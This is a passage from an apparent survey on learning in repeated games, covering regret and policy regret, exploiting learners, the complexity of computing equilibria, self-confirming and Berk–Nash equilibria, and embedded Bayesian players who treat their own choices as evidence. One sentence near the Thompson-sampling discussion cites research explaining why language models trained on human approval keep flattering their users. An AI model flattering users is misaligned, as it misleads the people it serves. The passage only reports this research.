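Regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so it leaves out how a player's moves affect them. An example is 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used throughout this report, against an opponent who plays tit for tat.

| | Total payoff | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 10 + 99 × 4 = 406 | 0 |
| **Always cooperate** | 100 × 8 = 800 | 2 |

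The defector has no regret, because cooperating would have earned him less against the moves he faced, nearly all of which were defections. The cooperator has regret, because defecting would have earned him more against the opponent's 100 cooperative moves, though the opponent would not have kept cooperating in response to defection. The defector therefore does better by this measure, despite earning half as much.

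The problem affects every no-regret rule. Each time a player cooperates, he earns 2 or 4 less than defection would have earned in that round, so the share of rounds in which he cooperates is at most half his regret per round. With exponential weights, that limit is about 8 per cent on average after 10,000 rounds and under 1 per cent after a million. Two such players end up defecting against each other however patient they are, so they cannot reach any of the cooperative equilibria of the folk theorem.

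In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret as a remedy. It compares what a player earned with what he would have earned by making the same move in every round, given how the opponent would have responded. Against tit for tat, the defector earned 406 over 100 rounds and would have earned 800 by cooperating throughout. His policy regret is therefore (800 − 406)/100 = 3.94 a round, while the cooperator has none.

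A player can reduce policy regret against tit for tat by trying each move for a block of rounds. Ten rounds of defection after a block of cooperation earn 10 + 9 × 4 = 46, while ten rounds of cooperation after a block of defection earn 0 + 9 × 8 = 72. He can tell which move is better because the opponent responds only to his last move.

No rule can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with a long memory. Suppose the opponent defects in the first round and afterwards either always repeats the player's first move (the repeater) or always plays the opposite (the contrarian). If the player cooperates first with probability q, he can earn at most 4 + 6q a round against the repeater, where always cooperating earns 8, and at most 10 − 6q against the contrarian, where always defecting earns 10. He falls short by at least 4 − 6q and 6q respectively, and for any q one of these is at least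 2. A Bayesian faces the same opponents but only has to do well on average under his own prior. A player who wants a guarantee has to restrict the opponents it covers, much as a prior does.

### Teaching a learner

An opponent who knows that a player is learning can take advantage of it. In the earlier example, the firm earns 2 from high effort and 3 from low effort when a customer buys the customised product, but only 1 in the equilibrium of the stage game. If the customer follows fictitious play, the firm can choose high effort until her counts lead her to buy the customised product, and from then on it earns 2. It can raise this to about 2.5 by alternating between high and low effort so that the frequency of high effort stays just above one half.

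The firm earns 2 through its reputation, even though the customer holds no prior in which it might be committed to high effort. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) shows that the same holds for any uncoupled rule that leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game that has one without randomising. Since the customer's rule doesn't use the firm's payoffs, she responds to the firm's play exactly as she would if the firm preferred high effort whatever she bought. Against a firm with that preference, the only equilibrium is high effort and the customised product, so her rule must lead her there. The ordinary firm can therefore imitate that firm and earn 2.

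The firm would therefore not want to follow such a rule itself. Schipper proves that no uncoupled rule of this kind is a best reply to itself when players choose rules for all games at once. On average over all games, anyone facing such a learner can get at least what he would get by committing to a move and letting the other respond. The result still holds if we consider only games in which each player has two moves, or only potential games. It fails for games in which the players can ignore each other's reasoning, such as those where one outcome is best for everybody.

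Hartline reviews work showing that some no-regret learners are even easier to exploit. In the following game, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Learner plays a | Learner plays b | Learner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays X** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader plays Y** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the leader commits to any fixed odds and the learner gives a best reply, the leader gets at most 0. But suppose the leader plays X for 1,000 rounds and then Y for 1,000 rounds against a learner who uses fictitious play. The learner plays a throughout the first half and for about 100 rounds of the second, until a's losses against Y have cancelled its gains against X. The learner then plays c for the remaining 900 rounds, because b's losses against X still outweigh its gains against Y. The leader earns 2 in each of those 900 rounds, which averages 0.9 a round over all 2,000.

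The learner ends with a total of 0. He would also have ended with 0 by always playing b or always playing c, so his regret is zero. His swap regret is positive, because he would have earned 900 more by playing b whenever he played c. The leader can't exploit a learner in this way if the learner's swap regret vanishes, because no strategy then earns the leader more in the long run than committing to the best fixed odds. But such a learner still defects against tit for tat.

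### Reaching Nash equilibrium without knowing the others' payoffs

Fictitious play, regret matching and exponential weights are all uncoupled, meaning that a player's rule doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule in which players adjust their mixed strategies based on everyone's current mixed strategies guarantees convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game.

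To see why, imagine three players in a circle with two moves each, where each one's best move depends only on what the next player does. Player 1 is indifferent when player 2's odds are even, say. He doesn't know the others' payoffs, and whenever player 2's odds are even, there are payoffs for the others that make the current odds a Nash equilibrium. If the rule is to stay at every equilibrium, player 1 must then keep his odds where they are, whatever they are and whatever player 3 is doing. Near equilibrium, his odds therefore change only in response to player 2's distance from even odds. The same goes for the others, so if d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the three players' small distances from equilibrium, their rates of change are

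c₁d₂, c₂d₃ and c₃d₁

for some constants. If the constants are positive, three deviations in the same direction feed each other and grow. If they are negative, the deviations swing back and forth more and more widely. No choice of non-zero constants makes every deviation die out.

Random search avoids this obstacle. In a rule that Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed in 2006, each player chooses moves with fixed probabilities for a long block of rounds, occasionally trying other moves. If another move did clearly better, he picks new probabilities at random; otherwise he keeps the old ones. The players keep searching until they reach an approximate equilibrium, where nobody has a reason to change, and they stay near one most of the time. Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi showed in 2007 that play converges fully if the players gradually tighten the test. Under a rule that Young published in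 2009, players who see only their own payoffs spend most of their time at an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, in most games that have one.

Such a search can take extremely long. Suppose ten players have two moves each, the game has a single equilibrium, in the interior, and each player has to draw odds within 0.05 of the right value. A joint draw then succeeds about once in ten billion blocks. Cleverer uncoupled rules can't avoid the problem in general, because each player starts out knowing only his own payoffs and reveals very little with each move. Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved that, in some games with two moves each, the information players must exchange to get near a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. This holds even if a small share of them may fail to play well.

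Players can approximate a coarse correlated equilibrium in far fewer rounds. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and two moves per player, exponential weights bring every player's expected regret down to 0.05 within about 1,100 rounds, regardless of the number of players.

### How hard is it to compute an equilibrium?

The difficulty remains even if a single computer knows every player's payoffs. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The standard example is to start at one end of a line in a huge network of lines and find another end, when one can ask only which point comes before or after a given point. Another end must exist, but nobody knows a quick way to find it.

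Approximate equilibria are easier to find than exact ones. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that a game with N moves for each player has an approximate equilibrium in which each player chooses evenly from a short list of moves, whose length grows like log N. A computer can try all such lists in about N^(log N) steps. This grows more slowly than an exponential, but for 1,000 moves it is roughly 10³⁰ steps, which is still far too many to run.

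Two results suggested that nobody could do much better, and OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 affected them differently. The hypothesis held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some positive c, where n is the number of variables. *Approximating the best Nash equilibrium*, by Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein, showed that a polynomial-time method for finding an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff would refute it. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports a running time for 3-SAT of 2 to a power of order n log log n/√(log n).

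Braverman and colleagues' hardness result has therefore lost its premise, but its conclusion may still be true. Their reduction still shows that a fast method for finding good equilibria would solve 3-SAT in time about 2^√n. The new algorithm is far slower than that. Leaving constants aside, it would cut the exponent by only about a third even with 2¹⁰⁰ variables. So if 3-SAT takes much longer than 2^√n, good equilibria are still hard to find.

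The premise of the other result still stands. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that N^(log N) is essentially the best possible time for finding any approximate equilibrium, if the network problem takes time 2ⁿ up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, point out that the new 3-SAT algorithms don't contradict this premise, because they save only logarithmic factors, which it already allows.

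The case for the hypothesis is nonetheless weaker than it was. Rubinstein defended it partly by noting how widely researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. His other argument still holds. Any method that only looks up neighbouring points in the network provably needs exponential time, so a faster method would have to exploit how the network is described.

Later work has extended this conclusion. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, shows that the method of Lipton and colleagues remains essentially optimal as the permitted error shrinks. The result assumes Rubinstein's hypothesis and a second conjecture about PPAD, a conjecture OpenAI has since proved. Deng and colleagues show that, under Rubinstein's hypothesis, for any fixed level of approximation, however crude, there is a fixed number of players for which it cannot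 be achieved in polynomial time.

Hartline concludes that if algorithms can't find Nash equilibria, neither can people, since a group of people following learning rules is an algorithm. This is a strong reason not to expect any simple rule to reach Nash equilibrium quickly in every game. But the hardness results concern worst-case games and have little bearing on the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can find the stage game's equilibrium immediately.

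## Learning that stops at false beliefs: self-confirming and Berk–Nash equilibrium

Since no simple rule reaches Nash equilibrium quickly in every game, many game theorists instead ask where learning could stop. A player stops learning when his observations no longer give him a reason to change his mind, which can happen while he is badly wrong about something he never observes.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

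*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines one point where learning can stop. In a self-confirming equilibrium, as in Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, each player gives a best reply to beliefs that are correct about everything that happens when the equilibrium is played but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise.

Suppose an entrant gets 2 by staying out of a market. If he enters, he gets 3 if the incumbent shares the market and 0 if the incumbent fights. Each incumbent earns more by sharing, and the entrant meets a different incumbent in every round, so no incumbent fights to build a reputation. The entrant stays out if he believes the chance of a fight is above one third. He then never sees how an incumbent responds to entry, so he keeps staying out and getting 2 when he could get 3.

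Where learning settles depends on what players can see. According to the survey *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009), if players see each other's complete strategies after every round, any steady state is a Nash equilibrium. When players move in turn, they see only the moves made, and learning can settle on outcomes that no Nash equilibrium produces.

### When the outcome is also a Nash outcome

Staying out is the outcome of the Nash equilibrium in which incumbents really would fight. Planning to fight doesn't lower their payoff, since nobody enters. Kalai and Lehrer's proof uses the same step when it replaces what players would do off the path of play with what their opponents expect them to do.

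According to the lecture slides *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)*, this step works when one belief justifies everything a player does, the player treats his opponents' behaviour as independent, and everyone can see who departed from the expected play.

The entry game shows what happens without the first condition. Suppose all incumbents share, half the entrants expect this and enter, and the other half expect a fight and stay out. Nobody sees anything that contradicts his beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, entrants would split this way only if entering and staying out were worth the same, which requires a third of incumbents to fight. But incumbents who face entry prefer to share, so no Nash equilibrium has this split.

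Three players can end up outside Nash equilibrium even if each holds a single belief. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) discusses a game like the following one, in which I have added the payoffs for players 1 and 2. Player 1 can quit or continue, and if he continues, player 2 has the same choice. If both continue, each gets 1. If either quits, player 3 chooses left or right without knowing who quit. Left gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 0, and right does the reverse.

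Player 1 continues because he expects player 3 to choose right, and player 2 continues because he expects left. Player 3 never moves, so neither finds out that they disagree. In a Nash equilibrium, both would have the same correct belief about player 3. Player 1 continues only if the probability of left is at most 1/3, and player 2 only if it is at least 2/3, so at least one of them would quit. Nor can we give player 3 a strategy that matches both expectations, because he would have to choose right if player 1 quit and left if player 2 quit, and he can't tell which of them quit.

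Dekel and colleagues also ask what changes if players know each other's payoffs. An entrant who knows that incumbents earn more by sharing will enter. In the three-player game, if player 3 prefers right whoever quit, player 2 can infer this and will quit. But if player 3 would prefer left after one player quits and right after the other does, players 1 and 2 can still disagree about what player 3 would do, because they may have different views about whom player 3 would suspect.

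### Paying to find out

A player who cares about the future has a reason to test his beliefs. Suppose the entrant thinks that either all incumbents share, with probability p, or all fight. He can enter once and continue only if the incumbent shares. With δ = 0.9, this plan is worth 30 if incumbents share and 18 if they fight, while staying out forever is worth 20, so he should enter if p is above 1/6. The threshold would be 2/3 if he cared only about the current round, and it is about 2 per cent with δ = 0.99. For any δ below 1, there is a positive p below which he never enters.

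Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, study a large population in which players live for a limited time, meet at random, and see only the moves in their own matches. New players who don't yet know how others play keep arriving, so some learning always goes on. If players live long and are very patient, the steady-state distribution of moves is close to that of a Nash equilibrium. In the entry game, young entrants would find out that incumbents share, so the population could not stay split between entering and staying out.

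Patience does less to correct beliefs about situations that seldom arise. An incumbent who meets an entrant once in a hundred rounds has little reason to experiment by fighting one, because he would have to wait a long time to use what he learned.

Ambiguity aversion further weakens the motive to experiment. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017), in *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, study a player who follows the smooth ambiguity model, updates by Bayes' rule and anticipates his own changes of mind when he plans. As he repeats an action, he learns the odds of its outcomes, but the odds for the alternatives stay unknown. He dislikes unknown odds, so he stays with the familiar action, a pattern Battigalli and colleagues call a "certainty trap".

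One of their examples is a version of Ellsberg's urn, with a third of the balls black and the rest yellow or green. The player bets on a colour and learns only whether he won. If he judges each bet by its worst case, he always bets on black and learns nothing about the other colours, even if there are no green balls and yellow would win two times in three. A player who thinks yellow and green are equally likely values all three bets the same today. If he cares at all about the future, he tries yellow or green, because he may discover which is more common.

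In the entry game, a player who looks only at the worst case never experiments, because staying out is worth more than entering once in that case at every δ below 1. At δ = 0.9, for example, staying out is worth 20 and entering once is worth 18.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that a player's beliefs and actions converge with probability 1, and that the final action is the best one for the current round given the final belief. For this result, it is enough that the player considers possible some account of the world that, given his actions, predicts the same observations as the true one, so he does not need a grain of truth.

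### A correct model and a wrong answer

The entrant learns nothing because he never varies his behaviour. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) prove in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* that even a player who keeps adjusting his behaviour generally does not find the truth.

In their leading example, an advertiser who spends effort x on a campaign sells α + βx plus random noise, and the campaign costs him x²/2. If he knew β, he would set x = β. He knows the form of the equation but not α or β, and he starts with a normal prior over both. Each round he chooses the x that is best given his current estimates.

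Suppose α and β are both 10, but the advertiser is nearly sure that they are 19 and 9. He chooses x = 9 and expects sales of 19 + 9 × 9 = 100. True average sales are 10 + 10 × 9, which is also 100, so he sees no sign that his beliefs are wrong. He earns 59.5 a round instead of the 60 he could earn.

His estimates still move a little with the noise, so x moves too. Any variation in x is evidence about β, but over time he gets less and less of it. The further x is from its past average, the more he learns about β, the more he revises his estimate, and the further x moves next time. So each round multiplies the gap between x and its average by a random factor that is as likely to be above 1 as below it by the same amount. A rise of 20 per cent followed by a fall of 20 per cent leaves 96 per cent of the original gap, so the gap tends to shrink. Kaji and colleagues show that it shrinks fast enough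 for the total evidence about β to stay finite.

In the advertising example, the advertiser therefore ends with a wrong estimate of β with probability 1, for almost every true pair (α, β). Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 advertisers with α and β equal to 10 and a common prior centred on the truth. After 5,000 rounds, their estimates had almost stopped changing. By chance alone, 56 per cent overestimated their baseline sales α and 44 per cent underestimated them.

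This advertiser ignores the value of information. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) gives him a discount factor δ and lets him experiment whenever it pays, but he still ends up wrong with probability 1 at every δ below 1. Once he is fairly confident, a small experiment costs him little but also teaches him little, and the value of further experiments becomes too low to sustain the variation he needs to learn the truth. He knows at the start that his best plan will leave him with a false belief, but any plan that would probably teach him the truth costs too much. Full learning is compatible with the best possible payoff only for an infinitely patient advertiser, who cares about his long-run average payoff, where the cost of experiments can become negligible.

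This result is compatible with Levine and Fudenberg's because theirs concerns the limit as players become very patient and their lives become long. The theorem also doesn't imply that the error will be large. In simulations with δ = 0.6 and a true β of 1, advertisers who began fairly confident that β was 0.5 had a median estimate of 0.53 after 1,000 rounds, and those who began fairly confident that it was 1.5 had a median estimate of 1.36. Data from elsewhere, or changes in x that the advertiser did not choose, could correct these estimates.

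### The best-fitting wrong model

The advertiser's prior allowed for the truth, but many people think in terms of a simple model that leaves it out. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study where such a person's beliefs settle.

Suppose the player in the earlier example, who thinks that his opponent cooperates either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, faces an opponent who cooperates 60 per cent of the time. Each cooperative move multiplies the odds of "80" against "20" by 4, and each defection divides them by 4. After 30 cooperative moves and 20 defections, the odds have been multiplied by 4¹⁰, or about a million. The player is then almost certain that the figure is 80, because 80, though wrong, is closer to 60 than 20 is.

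A model is "less wrong" if it has a lower Kullback–Leibler divergence, the relative entropy used earlier to measure forecast errors. The divergence is 0 for a model that gets the odds right and positive for any other. Here it is about 0.10 for "80" and 0.38 for "20". After t rounds, Bayes' rule has multiplied the odds in favor of the model with the lower divergence by roughly e raised to t times the difference between the divergences, so in the end only the models with the lowest divergence keep more than a negligible probability.

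When a player's own actions affect what he sees, the divergence has to be averaged over his actions, weighted by how often he takes them. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to a belief that gives probability 1 to that player's best-fitting models. Which models fit best and how he plays therefore depend on each other. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium under mild conditions. They also prove that if players keep updating by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

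### The monopolist

Esponda and Pouzo's main example is a monopolist with no costs who can charge 2 or 10. On average he sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, with random noise of standard deviation 1. He is sure that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits average sales at both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, values he has ruled out.

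If he always charges 2, the best-fitting model is a = 40, b = 3. It predicts sales of 34 at the low price, which is correct, and 10 at the high price. He therefore expects revenue of 100 from the high price and 68 from the low one, so he switches. If he always charges 10, every best-fitting model has a − 10b = 2. With a = 37 and b = 3.5, for example, he would expect to sell 30 units at the low price and earn 60 instead of 20, so he switches back.

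In the only equilibrium, he charges 2 in 35 rounds out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one. The best-fitting model is then a = 40 and b = 10/3:

| Price | True average sales | Sales he expects | True revenue | Revenue he expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 34 | 33.3 | 68 | 66.7 |
| **10** | 2 | 6.7 | 20 | 66.7 |

He thinks the two prices are equally good. If he charged 10 less often, the best fit would make it look better than 2, and if he charged it more often, it would look worse. He can't detect his mistake from his overall revenue, because it averages (35 × 68 + 20)/36 = 66.7, exactly what he expects.

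Unlike the entrant, the monopolist has plenty of evidence, because he charges both prices repeatedly throughout the game. He updates by Bayes' rule from a single prior, so he is dynamically consistent. Because of the noise, any single sales figure is possible under his model, but his prior gives probability zero to the long-run averages he will observe, so Kalai and Lehrer's condition fails. Weinstein's person, who holds a simple model and checks it, would do better here. A typical sale at the high price is more than four standard deviations below what the monopolist expects, and a few of these would be enough to discard the model.

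Wrong models can also produce false beliefs about cause and effect. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises or criticises a student after one performance and then watches the next. The two performances are independent, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one whatever the instructor says, but he does not account for this regression to the mean. If he praises every above-average performance and criticises the rest, then under his best-fitting model, criticism raises the next performance by 0.8 standard deviations and praise lowers it by as much. He then starts to criticise performances slightly above average.

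Other wrong models are harmless. If taxes rise more than in proportion to income, someone who wrongly thinks the tax schedule is a straight line, and fits one to his own tax bills, still gets the slope right near his income and works the right amount. Someone who instead mistakes his average tax rate for the rate on his next euro works too much.

If players' models include the truth, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a self-confirming equilibrium. If their observations also reveal the consequences of every available action, it is a Nash equilibrium. The extreme form of cursed equilibrium is another special case of Berk–Nash equilibrium, because a cursed trader's model leaves out the link between other traders' information and their actions.

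There may be several Berk–Nash equilibria, and chance can determine which one a player reaches. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one model at random according to his current beliefs and acts as if it were true. In a case with two actions and two wrong models, the player ends up at one of two equilibria, each with a definite probability. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related concept to explain why language models trained on human approval may keep flattering their users.

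### Whether wrong models survive competition

The monopolist earns about 1.3 less a round than he would by always charging 2. Even so, *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) shows that people with better models need not displace people with worse ones when they play against each other. In the paper's framework, groups with different models meet in pairs, each player can tell which group his opponent belongs to, and a group grows if its members' true payoffs are higher.

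The two firms from the discussion of evidential equilibrium show how a false belief can raise a firm's profit. If each produces 40, the profit per unit is 120 minus total output, or 40, and each firm earns 1,600. Now suppose the first manager has an illusion of control. He thinks that the profit per unit depends only on his own output q and equals 60 − q/2, so he produces 60. His rival, who understands the market and knows whom he faces, maximizes his own profit by producing 30. The profit per unit is then 30, just as the first manager predicted, and he earns 1,800 while his rival earns 900. His false belief commits him to a high output, which leads the rival to produce less.

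A fixed false belief is less useful when conditions vary. If demand rises so that the profit per unit is 240 minus total output, two managers with correct models each produce 80 and earn 6,400. Against a rival with the correct model, a manager who still believes in 60 − q/2 produces 60 and earns only 5,400. One who keeps the false slope but re-estimates the intercept arrives at 120 − q/2, produces 120 and earns 7,200. Under conditions given by He and Libgober, the correct model is vulnerable only to wrong models that still learn from data in this way.

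Learning also makes a model's success depend on how common it is. If two managers with the same illusion met, both would produce 60 and make no profit, so their data would lead them to other beliefs. He and Libgober find cases in which a wrong model does worse than a correct one against every kind of opponent while it is rare, but better once it is common, because its holders then learn mostly from each other.

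### Doubting one's own model

Formenti's (2026) master's thesis, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies players who, unlike the monopolist, suspect that their list of models is incomplete. They keep a set of conjectures that their observations can't refute, and treat each one as an approximation. They value an action by how it would do if the truth differed somewhat from a conjecture, giving less weight to larger differences.

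Such doubt can rule out a Nash equilibrium as a resting point. Suppose incumbents are indifferent between sharing and fighting, and a third of them fight. Entering then pays 2 on average, the same as staying out, and in one Nash equilibrium some entrants enter and others do not. An entrant who estimates the share of fighters at one third but fears that this may be slightly off strictly prefers to stay out, because a few more fights would bring his average payoff from entering below 2, while staying out always pays 2. If all entrants share this fear, nobody enters.

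Formenti proves that better feedback about others' play can only shrink the set of actions such players can settle on. For Battigalli and colleagues' players, greater caution enlarges the set because it makes untried actions less attractive. This is not true in general, because a player who doubts his model may also doubt the results of his usual action. But it does hold if players see their own payoffs and doubt only what their observations leave open.

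## Treating one's own choice as evidence, and learning how strong it is

In nearly all the theories so far, a player learns about the others only by watching them. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami's evidential reasoner also treats his own choice as evidence about theirs, but his projection function never changes, so he cannot find out whether others resemble him. He could do better by assigning a prior probability to the resemblance and updating it by Bayes' rule after every round.

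### Dependency equilibria

Players who see a link between their own choices and other people's need an equilibrium concept that allows for it. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, proposed one, and Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, worked out its theory. All players share a single probability distribution p over the combinations of moves. For each move a player might make, p gives the odds of what the others will do if he makes it. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every move a that a player makes with positive probability does at least as well, by its own odds, as any other move b does by the odds that go with b:

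Σ u(a, y) p(y given a) ≥ Σ u(b, y) p(y given b).

Here u is the player's payoff, and the sums run over the others' possible moves y. If the choices are independent, the odds are the same for a and b, and the condition is that of a Nash equilibrium.

With the usual payoffs of 8, 0, 10 and 4, the following distribution is a dependency equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
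|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 5/14 | 2/14 |
| **Player defects** | 2/14 | 5/14 |

A player who cooperates expects the other to cooperate with probability 5/7, so cooperating is worth 8 × 5/7, or about 5.7. If he defects, he expects the other to cooperate with probability only 2/7, and defecting is also worth about 5.7. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player whom the mediator told to cooperate would still expect the other to cooperate with probability 5/7 if he disobeyed. Defecting would then look worth about 8.3, more than cooperating.

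It is also a dependency equilibrium for both players to cooperate with certainty. The definition requires the probability of the other player's move given one's own defection, even though defection never happens here. Spohn and colleagues obtain it much as Kreps and Wilson did, as a limit of distributions in which every move has positive probability. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, a player who defects is certain that the other does too, and so expects 4 instead of 8.

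Spohn and colleagues argue that a player's choice can be evidence about the other player's choice even when neither affects the other, because the two choices can have a common cause. Game theorists usually assume that a choice with no effect on the other player's choice is no evidence about it either. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the two criminals have worked together for years and could have shaped each other's beliefs and desires before the police separate them. The standard objection is that a player must regard his own choice as free of outside causes while he is making it. Spohn answers that the player can also take a wider view, in which his beliefs and desires cause his choice just as other people's cause theirs. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami thought of evidential reasoning as a useful habit, whereas Spohn and colleagues consider it rational.

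Spohn and colleagues prove that any outcome that gives everyone at least as much as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. The concept therefore permits many outcomes, including absurd ones. Suppose two people get 2 each if both go left, 1 each if both go right, and nothing if they go different ways. In one dependency equilibrium they never meet, because each is sure that the other will do the opposite of whatever he does. The definition does not cover how they came to believe this. Spohn and colleagues leave games with several moves for later work.

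### Learning how similar the opponent is

Repetition lets a player test the resemblance. Suppose he thinks that with probability s the opponent decides exactly as he does in every round, and that otherwise the opponent cooperates half the time at random. His expected payoffs for one round are

cooperate: 8s + 4(1 − s) = 4 + 4s

defect: 4s + 7(1 − s) = 7 − 3s.

Cooperation looks better when s is above 3/7. (At exactly 3/7, a player who is equally likely to make either move holds the beliefs in the table above.)

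Let s start at 1/2, so that cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5.5. He cooperates, and so does the opponent. If his own move was equally likely whether or not the opponent resembles him, only the match matters. It was certain if the opponent decides as he does and had a probability of one half otherwise, so s rises to

½ ÷ (½ + ½ × ½) = 2/3.

A second match raises it to 4/5. A single mismatch lowers it to 0, after which he defects for good.

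Against someone who always defects, this player loses 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the cooperator with the fixed identity function gets 0 forever. Unlike the player in the earlier two-round game, he keeps to his plans, because for him the record and his own choice bear on the same number. When he sees the cooperation he expected, s rises, and cooperating again is then worth 6.7, compared with 5 for defecting. A match is equally likely whether he cooperates or defects, so his move doesn't affect how much he learns, and the best move for the current round is also part of the best plan at any δ.

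He can learn even from mutual defection. If s starts at 1/10, he defects, but the odds of resemblance double each time the players' choices match. After three rounds in which both defect, s is 8/17, and he begins to cooperate.

Giving up after one mismatch is harsh, and it follows from assuming that a similar opponent always makes the same move. If a similar opponent makes the same move only nine times in ten, cooperation requires s above about 0.54. For a player who starts with s at 2/3, a mismatch lowers s to 0.29 and he defects. Two matches in a row then raise s to 0.56, and he cooperates again.

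### Embedded Bayesian players

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* turns this idea into a general theory. It is motivated by AI, where two interacting programs may be copies of one model, but it covers any player who is uncertain about himself as well as others. Each hypothesis of such an "embedded" Bayesian player specifies a strategy for every player, including himself. Under any one hypothesis, the players choose independently given the history. But he doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so his own move is evidence about which one is, and therefore about the opponent's simultaneous move.

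To evaluate a move, the player supposes that he has made it, updates by Bayes' rule, forecasts the others' moves and plans ahead from there. After the round he updates on his own move as well as theirs. His prior determines what he would expect to see after each move in each history, so he can plan as though he faced a single environment that responds to him in a fixed way. A plan that is best at the start can then remain best after every history, which makes him dynamically consistent. The prior has to give every history positive probability, a condition the paper calls a grain of uncertainty. Otherwise, he could not work out what a move would indicate if he was sure he would never make it.

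A subjective embedded equilibrium is a version of Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium in which each player also has beliefs about his own strategy and works out his best reply in the way just described. As in Kalai and Lehrer's equilibrium, players' beliefs about the resulting play must be correct, though the ε-version allows errors of up to ε.

The convergence theorem concerns players who repeat a game forever and see every move. If each has a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth, then for any ε above 0 there is a round from which, with probability above 1 − ε, they play an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. The proof relies on Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, as Kalai and Lehrer's does. But here the truth to which a player's prior must give positive weight includes the player's own strategy, which depends on that prior. Such priors are hard to construct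 because changing the prior to make room for the truth may also change the truth.

When a player's beliefs about himself and about the others are independent, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's, and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Linked beliefs can lead elsewhere. The paper's main example has two identical players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who care only about the current round. Each gives probability α to the other being his copy, and otherwise takes the other's strategy to be an independent draw from a large pool. Because they are copies, they always make the same move. After k rounds of mutual defection, each puts the probability of a copy at

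α/(α + (1 − α)mₖ),

where mₖ is the probability that a strategy from the pool would have defected in all k rounds. If mₖ keeps shrinking towards zero, the players eventually start to cooperate and never stop. Suppose instead that α is 0.1 and a fifth of the pool always defects. Then mₖ never falls below 1/5, the probability of a copy never exceeds 0.36, and cooperation never looks worthwhile. The two copies defect forever, and each can explain everything he sees.

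The prior therefore determines whether they cooperate. The paper argues that α should be large because a world with two identical players is simpler to describe than one with two different players. This argument is reasonable for copies of a program but weaker for two strangers, who may have little in common beyond being human.

### Matches that prove little

A player who always makes the same move gets poor evidence about resemblance. Suppose the opponent cooperates unconditionally. The player who began at s = 1/2 also cooperates, sees ten matches in ten rounds and raises s to 1024/1025. He forecasts every move correctly, but he is wrong about what the opponent would do in a round where he himself defected, and his choice depends on that.

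Even with the unconditional cooperator in his prior, the player can't tell that opponent from a copy while he keeps cooperating, because both cooperate too. Let w be the probability he gives to a copy once he has excluded everyone else. Defecting is worth 10 − 6w in the current round and cooperating is worth 8, so a player who considers only that round cooperates whenever w is above 1/3. With δ = 0.9, defecting once as a test and then playing the best response to what it reveals is worth 76 against a copy and 100 against the unconditional cooperator, while cooperating forever is worth 80 against either. He therefore tests if w is below 5/6. Above that he keeps cooperating and never learns which opponent he faces, much like the entrant who stays out of the market.

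The equilibrium concept doesn't exclude such beliefs either. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that could not arise if the players shared one account of how they resemble each other. When players must also learn their own payoffs, even any combination of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, because a player can believe that any departure from his habits would be disastrous.

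The record of play also doesn't show why the moves match. The paper describes a player who wrongly thinks that his cooperation makes the opponent cooperate. He can end up behaving just like a player who regards his own cooperation only as evidence. So more rounds cannot resolve the remaining dispute over whether evidence of this kind is a reason to act.

### Causal decision theory and its changes of plan

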